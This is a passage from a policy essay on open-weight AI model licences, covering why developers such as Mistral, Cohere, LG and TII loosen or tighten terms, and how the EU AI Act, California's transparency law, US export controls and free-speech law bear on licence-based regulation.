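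The link is easier to see at TII, a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government. A government that wants its country to be known for AI gains more from a widely used model than from a few royalties, and TII mentioned national standing as a benefit. This would also explain why TII gave up its royalty before it could have earned much from it.

### When a restriction stops paying

The need for sales explains more of the changes than the other theories do, including the times when Mistral tightened its terms. Suppose a developer sells 40 commercial licences a year for a restricted model, at $50,000 each:

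licence income = 40 × $50,000 = $2 million

If it released the model under Apache 2.0, it would lose that income. But 3,000 companies might then use the model, and 2% of them might pay $100,000 a year for hosting, custom training or technical support:

service income = 3,000 × 2% × $100,000 = $6 million

The restriction now costs the developer $4 million a year, which is a good reason to drop it. But if the developer dropped it and cheaper hosting companies took two-thirds of the paying customers, service income would fall to $2 million and the developer would be no better off than it is now. Its best choice would then be to let everyone use the model except rival hosts.

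These figures are invented, but the developers' businesses fit the pattern. Cohere sells North, a workplace platform that runs on its models. Mistral offers custom training and private installations, and it told customers in January 2025 that it would sell specialised models alongside its open ones. Openness has also become a selling point. In July 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, urged companies to choose open models, arguing that closed providers keep customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that this pitch "ends at Mistral's door".

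Hardware may help explain why Mistral restricts hosts and Cohere doesn't. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, so most customers will rent access from a host, and Mistral wants to be paid when they do. Command A+ runs on a single B200, a chip from the previous generation that many of Cohere's customers can afford to own.

By the same reasoning, developers can bring back a restriction when they need it for sales. In July 2026 Cohere signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in support of open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Going back to non-commercial terms would now be embarrassing for Cohere, but Mistral added a revenue limit to Medium 3.5 despite its public commitment to Apache 2.0.

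### Bans on harm that went with the sales terms

When Cohere and LG switched to Apache 2.0, they dropped both the commercial limits and the bans on harmful uses for their new models. Neither company explained why in its announcement. LG reported an average score of 94.6 on two safety tests for K-EXAONE 2.0, so it evidently still cared how the model behaves, but its licence no longer forbids using the model for fraud.

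According to Cohere's *Command A+* (2026), customers who use the company's own deployments must follow its usage policy, while people who download the weights from Hugging Face receive them under Apache 2.0. Phishing through Cohere's service would therefore breach a contract, but phishing with a downloaded copy would not breach the licence.

Adding a separate usage policy to the Apache licence would probably not help. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad and unconditional to allow limits on use. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' licences and model cards don't refer to it. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache text for AI models and attaching an acceptable use policy as part of the licence.

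TII's Apache licence for Falcon 40B did not ban harmful uses. TII added a ban with Falcon 180B and kept it when it lifted the hosting limit. A developer can therefore stop charging for a model and still forbid people to use it for harassment. However, customers' lawyers then have to read an unfamiliar licence, which is one of the problems developers avoid by choosing Apache 2.0. A company that wants as many users as possible therefore has a commercial reason to drop its bans on harmful uses, even if it still believes in them.

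### Copies already released

A developer can loosen the terms on an old model at any time, as TII did with Falcon 40B, but it can seldom tighten them. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to everyone who receives a copy. If TII decided in 2027 to charge a royalty on Falcon 40B again, a firm that already had the model could keep using it for free, as long as it followed the Apache conditions. Anyone who got a copy from that firm would have the same permission. TII could still remove the model from its own pages and set stricter terms for the next Falcon.

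The standard MIT licence doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", so a developer that released weights under it might claim the right to withdraw permission. But a court might well protect a company that had built a product relying on the licence. Even if the developer won, it would have to find the copies held by others to stop their use.

Old restrictions also remain in force when a developer releases a newer model on looser terms. EXAONE 4.0 is still limited to research and education, even though K-EXAONE 2.0 is free for any use. This hardly matters to a large company, which can switch to the newer model. A start-up with a single graphics card can run the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 in compressed form but not the 750-billion-parameter K-EXAONE 2.0, so LG's old limit still restricts it. It could, however, choose a small Apache-licensed model from another developer, such as one of Mistral's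 Ministral 3 models.

Safety measures that a developer adds later also don't reach old copies. According to Cornelißen, Mistral found after the preview of Large 4 that the model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Someone who wants to use the model for such attacks has a reason to keep the October version.

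## Whether public rules could rest on licences

Developers drop their restrictions when it suits their business, so a government that wants lasting limits on open weights may try to write licences into law. The European Union exempts some models from certain duties if they have the right type of licence. California has required developers to include a particular term in their licences, and a US agency has considered government approval of licences before release.

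In this debate, "licensing" can also mean requiring developers to get a government permit to develop, publish or export a model. A licence on weights instead restricts the people who download them.

### The EU's exemption for open licences

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market. Almost any modern language model qualifies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that many.

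The duties depend partly on the licence, as the table shows.

| Duty | Restrictive licence | Free and open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
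| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained which licences count as free and open-source. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The Commission also treats free academic use combined with paid business use as a way of making money from the model, which rules out the open-source exemption.

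Cohere's non-commercial licence and LG's EXAONE licences clearly fail this test. Mistral's revenue threshold for Devstral 2 and its requirement that hosting companies get permission to use Large 4 almost certainly fail too. The Apache licence on releases such as Cohere's Command A+ and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 qualifies.

Bans on harmful use are harder to classify. The Commission says a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and the same or comparable terms for later copies. It later lets developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. TII's ban on exploiting children would surely qualify, but its ban on disparaging people might not, because disparagement seldom threatens anyone's safety.

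The exemption is useful, but it mostly saves paperwork. It spares Cohere, LG and TII from appointing a representative in the EU, which Mistral, as a French company, does not need. It therefore gives developers a small reason to drop commercial limits and no reason to add bans on harmful uses. This fits the Commission's aims of encouraging research and recognising that published weights already provide some transparency, but it means the exemption does not use licences to control misuse.

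The Act also exempts whole AI systems under free licences, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists several exceptions, including high-risk systems and prohibited practices. Someone who builds a high-risk system from an open model therefore can't rely on the model's licence to avoid the rules.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption altogether. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common estimate of training compute is:

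operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training an Apache-licensed model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model ten times larger, with the same data and licence, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and has to meet every duty in the table. Legislators explained in the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 104*) that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model.

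A licence can also affect who has to comply. Suppose a Korean developer supplies a model to a Japanese company, which builds it into a product sold in Germany. The Commission would normally treat the Korean developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the Japanese company becomes the provider instead. The model still reaches Germany, but the Commission can pursue the Japanese company rather than the Korean developer.

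The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### California's required terms

California's AI Transparency Act went further and required developers to put a particular term in their contracts. It covers images, video and audio, so it does not apply to models that generate only text. Providers must embed a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, that identifies the company, the AI system and the time of creation.

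Anyone who runs a model on their own machine might disable the marks that identify its output as AI-generated. The original text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* therefore told providers to require licensees, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add them. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Government lawyers could seek penalties and ask a court to stop licensees who kept using the system, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

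These rules took effect in August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains, but California amended them on 30 September through SB 1000, with immediate effect. Legislators had considered requiring faster revocation. A California Legislature analysis describes a draft with a 48-hour deadline, and a later draft set it at 72 hours. A group of companies that included GitHub objected to the later draft. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* explains that Apache 2.0 grants permission irrevocably, so a developer that has released a model under it can't cancel that permission because of a Californian law.

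The final version no longer requires revocation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to either revoke the licence or notify the licensee of the breach. A licensee that receives notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using every copy, and to report which it has done. If the licensee doesn't report, or admits that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

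The amendment also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers much smaller developers.

This design is better than automatic revocation because the studio's duty to repair or stop comes from the statute, so it matters less whether the weights are copyrightable or the licence is irrevocable. But the developer has to act only if it knows that an "identifiable" licensee has altered the system, and it does not have to investigate. A developer that publishes weights without a login will seldom know who its licensees are, so someone who disables the marks on a home computer and tells nobody faces little risk.

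Henderson and Lemley criticised the original version for relying on a contract term that might go unenforced, and called it "a best-effort approach with very little incentive to comply". The amendment addresses part of this criticism by involving the Attorney General, but it still depends on the developer learning about the change.

### Government approval of licences

In a July 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on internet policy, discussed another approach. According to Henderson and Lemley, NTIA suggested as one option that an agency "could require review and approval of model licenses" before a developer released the weights or at later stages of a gradual release. Neither Congress nor a federal agency seems to have adopted this option.

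An agency could correct many of the drafting faults in existing licences. For example, it could require Cohere to put its usage policy in a separate agreement that doesn't depend on copyright, LG to add an exception for safety tests, or TII to give businesses notice before changing its list of prohibited uses. With standard terms, users wouldn't have to study a new licence for each model.

Reviewing a model's licence would tell an agency little about the model. If testing showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, improving the licence would hardly make it safe. The agency would also have less reason to delay a release over the licence's wording if testing found no serious danger. An agency that can stop publication should therefore spend most of its effort testing models.

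Approval would be more useful for gradual releases, in which a developer first gives the weights to a small group and later to more people. The agency could check that the recipients were known, had signed an agreement and had secure computers. Weights released this way could still leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

### Rules that do not depend on a licence

Governments can also regulate users, hosts, cloud companies or developers directly.

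| Rule | Who must comply | Use after publication | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a harmful use | Anyone within the law's reach | Applies to every copy | Private use is hard to detect |
| Duty on model hosts | Websites that offer weights | Can remove public copies | Private copies and foreign sites |
| Duty on cloud providers | Companies that rent out computers | Can stop a known customer | Users' own machines |
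| Gated download | The developer | Identifies the first recipients | People who get later copies |
| Control before publication | The developer | None, once the weights are public | Foreign developers and unforeseen dangers |

Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes against harmful uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent. A statute applies to someone who found the model on a file-sharing site just as it does to someone who accepted the licence. Elected lawmakers also have to debate a statute in public, whereas a developer can write its terms alone and choose to enforce only those that protect its sales. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that developers would have even fewer tools to prevent misuse if courts didn't enforce licence terms.

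The main weakness of statutes is that they usually work after somebody has done something wrong. That may be acceptable for fraud, since a court can punish the offender and sometimes return the money. It is much less acceptable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, so governments also look for ways to intervene earlier.

Rules can target the sites that host models. From 1 January 2027, an earlier amendment to California's Act will forbid websites that offer models for download from knowingly providing systems that don't add the required disclosures. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the rule applies whether or not the site charges users. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a page without knowing who has already downloaded the model. But the rule covers only systems that the site knows don't comply, and a site with millions of models can't inspect them all by hand.

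Cloud companies see other evidence, because a customer who rents 500 graphics chips has an account, a payment method and a pattern of use. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policy should pay more attention to areas such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. This approach works best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. As smaller models improve, it will cover a smaller share of dangerous uses.

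Gated downloads are a milder measure. Chae and colleagues suggest adding "friction" by having users acknowledge safety information and agree to terms before they receive the weights. The European Commission accepts identity checks for safety, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. But if a developer also uses the personal data for marketing, the Commission treats this like charging for the model, so a developer that asks for users' email addresses and then sends them advertisements could lose its exemption.

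Controls before publication are the only ones in the table that can keep a model off everyone's computers, but their mistakes are also the hardest to correct. Officials can't undo the approval of a dangerous model, and if they block a harmless one, researchers and small businesses lose something useful and nobody can measure how much.

### The American debate in 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 made control before publication a pressing question in the United States. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export permit to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

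The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models may need government permits, but criticises officials for improvising with export law, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and calls for a new statute designed for AI.

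The order could work, even crudely, only because Anthropic hosted the models and could turn them off. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right "chokepoints", because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

An earlier American rule avoided the problem by excluding published weights. The Biden administration introduced it in January 2025 to control exports of the weights of certain advanced models. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for covering only a narrow group of closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

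The second event came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from one of Anthropic's models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using its outputs to train rival models, but officials evidently did not expect those terms to solve the problem.

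Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia both opposed a general ban on open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed controlling exports of advanced chips, preventing large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Of these, only preventing distillation overlaps with a common licence term, and a licence on someone else's weights would not help enforce it.

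Opponents of restrictions also made an economic argument. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that customers leaving expensive closed models for free ones is ordinary competition. It found the complaint that China uses free models to win markets more plausible, but treated it as a trade dispute. An August essay in Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models.

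Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* called a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argued that openness should not excuse developers from reducing foreseeable risks. This seems right, since a fraudster gets the same help from a model whether he downloads it or rents it, and the developer can take some precautions before release in either case.

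A ban would also be difficult to carry out. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) whether governments could implement one, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own digital technology. Another essay in Just Security points out that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to verify their customers, and would do little about misuse at home.

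### Free speech

If publishing weights is a form of speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution also limits how far the government can restrict it, whether through permits or required licence terms.

Discussions of this question usually start with an old dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a federal district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech. The essay argues that this does not create a general right to distribute weights. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer can read source code to learn what its author meant.

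Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and that restrictions on them should therefore face strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government has to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* falls between the two. It doesn't treat a chatbot's opinions as messages from the chatbot's maker to the user, but it accepts that some laws on weights could violate the Constitution.

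Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any permit system. These might resemble the limits that the US Supreme Court placed on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The court required censors to decide quickly, and to prove their case before a judge if they wanted to stop a film. An agency that reviewed licences under the NTIA's option might need similar limits, since a slow review could delay publication indefinitely.

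Free speech also affects what a required licence term could contain. Henderson and Lemley observe that a developer can forbid some hateful or false content that American lawmakers might not be able to ban, because the First Amendment limits the government and not private companies. But if a statute required every developer to include the same ban, a court would probably treat it as the government's own restriction.

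### A licence term for a tool-only regime

A tool-only regime would allow narrow or tool-like AI and forbid highly general systems that act on their own. Such rules are a more demanding test for licences than hidden marks in pictures. In plain words, a licence would need a term like this:

> You may not train this model, or connect it to other software, so that it pursues goals across many kinds of work without a person approving each important step. You may not help anyone else do so. Anyone you give the model to must accept the same rule.

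The term needs the words "connect it to other software" because a term limited to training would not cover people who turn a language model into an agent without changing its weights. They can do this by writing a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next action and carries it out.

Other words would cause arguments. A travel assistant that compares flights, books a hotel and emails the guests could count as doing three kinds of work or one. A company could have an employee approve 200 steps an hour without reading them. Regulators could list important steps, such as spending money, copying the model to another computer or changing its own instructions, but users would then design agents to avoid the listed steps.

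Developers are unlikely to adopt such a term voluntarily. None of the four has one for its open weights, and Mistral promotes Large 4 for "agentic coding", which the term might well forbid. Developers that have already dropped simpler restrictions would have an even stronger commercial reason to avoid this one.

The EU already presumes that most language models are general-purpose, because one model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a disease. If a tool-only law forbids such generality in itself, the developer breaks the law by releasing the model, whatever users promise. A licence can at most help with the law's limits on autonomy, by restricting how much autonomy people give to a model that the law allows.

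### Following one model

Suppose the EU has adopted a tool-only law, and a French developer then releases a 30-billion-parameter model for drafting and checking documents. The developer includes the term above and requires users to log in and accept it.

The licence term works reasonably well at release. A logistics company in Lyon accepts it, and its lawyers stop a plan to let the model run the warehouse overnight. A student also accepts it but ignores it on his own computer, and although he is still bound by it, nobody knows he has broken it.

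One user then posts the weights, without the licence, on a mirror (a second site that offers the same file). A stranger who downloads the model there has not agreed to the licence, so in practice the developer cannot enforce the contract against her and has only a doubtful copyright claim.

The stranger fine-tunes the model to plan and carry out long projects, using 100 million tokens of examples. The developer originally used 10 trillion tokens. By the estimate above, her training takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the original amount. The European Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Her training falls far below that threshold, though the Commission could make an exception, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes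 the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

That threshold makes sense for paperwork, because it spares thousands of small projects from documenting a whole model. It would cover a company such as Cursor, whose own training for Composer 2 took about three times as much computing power as the Kimi base, according to its vice-president. But a modification that takes little computing power can change how a model behaves, so a tool-only law would have to be based on the modified model's behaviour rather than the amount of training.

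Finally, a company in a country outside the regime hosts the stranger's version and sells access to customers in the EU. The customers never receive the weights or see the French licence. The developer could ask a French court for an order against the host, but the host never accepted the terms and the court has no direct power over it. The EU could act against the customers, or order payment and network companies to cut off the service, but it would not need the licence for either step.

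| Stage | Does the term bind the user? | What public law could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Official download | Yes, by contract | Punish a known company that breaks it |
| Mirror | Not by contract, if the licence is missing | Order local sites to remove the file |
| Fine-tuned version | Only if its maker or user agreed, or copyright applies | Ban the resulting system directly |
| Foreign host | Probably not | Restrict customers, payments or network access |
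| Developer outside the regime | There may be no such term | Restrict imports and use, or negotiate a treaty |

The case in the last row does not depend on a leak. A developer outside the regime can publish an autonomous agent under Apache 2.0, and that licence allows anyone in Lyon to download it. If that model is as good as the French one, the people most interested in building agents will start with it, and the French term would then mainly restrict those who were willing to follow it.

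Controls on advanced chips might slow a foreign developer before it trained the model. A treaty might lead its government to adopt similar rules, and neither measure depends on the terms of the French developer's licence.

### What a licence would need

For a licence to carry real weight in public regulation, governments would have to change at least five things.

- A statute would have to apply the required terms to everyone who holds a copy, whether or not they agreed to them. This would avoid most of the doubts about copyright and contract. California's amended Act does something similar for known licensees.
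- A public body would need the power and the staff to enforce the terms. Developers have little reason to pay for a lawsuit when the victim is someone else. An attorney general can act for the victim, order a company to produce records and ask a court to stop the conduct.
- Developers would have to know who receives the weights, at least for the most dangerous models. A verified list would help investigators to trace a leak, especially if each recipient's copy had a hidden mark. But it would end anonymous downloads and create a list of people that thieves or governments could abuse.
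- Hosts and cloud companies would need duties to keep the terms with the model, respond to notices and stop identified violators. Without those duties, the terms could disappear at the first new upload.
- Other countries would have to recognise the terms and enforce orders against people within their borders. Otherwise users could move the model to a foreign host, as in the French example.

Some of these changes conflict with existing rules. California's amendment forbids providers from demanding more personal information for access to their systems than compliance strictly requires. A developer that wanted names and addresses to trace future breaches might therefore need a clearer legal basis. The EU's limits on personal data in open releases cause a similar problem.

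Even if governments made all five changes, control would depend mainly on the statute, the regulator and the hosts. The licence would mainly be a way to tell people what the law required of them. The student who runs an agent at home would still be hard to find, but the licence would be useful because a company that had accepted the term could hardly claim not to know the rule.

### A cheap supplement or false confidence

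Licences still have a role in regulation because a developer can attach one in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. Henderson and Lemley, though sceptical, accept that developers can use licence terms to show what they consider acceptable and to persuade companies that want to avoid litigation to comply. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should honour contracts even when a court would not enforce them.

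Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult, but propose combining licences with better safety documentation, user reports, and rules under which hosts remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Developers could also earn badges or better placement in search results for careful releases. Chae and colleagues think these voluntary measures could be more flexible than regulation and reduce the pressure for stricter laws.

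Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms can create "a false sense of security", because officials may believe that a developer has a remedy against misuse when it probably doesn't. They cite the NTIA's 2024 inquiry, which asked whether open models could reduce fairness in areas such as health care, criminal justice and housing. Meta responded by pointing to its guides for developers and to Llama 2's ban on certain high-risk uses, but neither prevented users from using the model in those ways.

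An invented example shows why it matters whether a licence adds to other safeguards or replaces them. Suppose that without any safeguards people would seriously misuse a model 100 times. Filtering dangerous material from the training data would prevent 40% of these cases, and a licence would prevent 3% of the remainder:

filter and licence: 100 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 58 cases

licence alone: 100 × 0.97 = 97 cases

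Adding the licence to the filter prevents about two more cases, which may well be worth an afternoon's work. But if officials let the developer skip the filter because the licence already forbids the misuse, 39 more cases occur, so false confidence in the licence causes far more harm than the licence prevents.

Regulators can ask whether a rule would still protect people if the worst users ignored the licence. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models meet that condition better than its exemption for open licences, because developers must assess and reduce the risks whatever licence terms they attach. A rule that accepted a licence ban on autonomous agents in place of testing would not meet it. Where the possible harm is small and the likely users are established companies, requiring a licence term may be enough, since most of these companies can be found and have something to lose.
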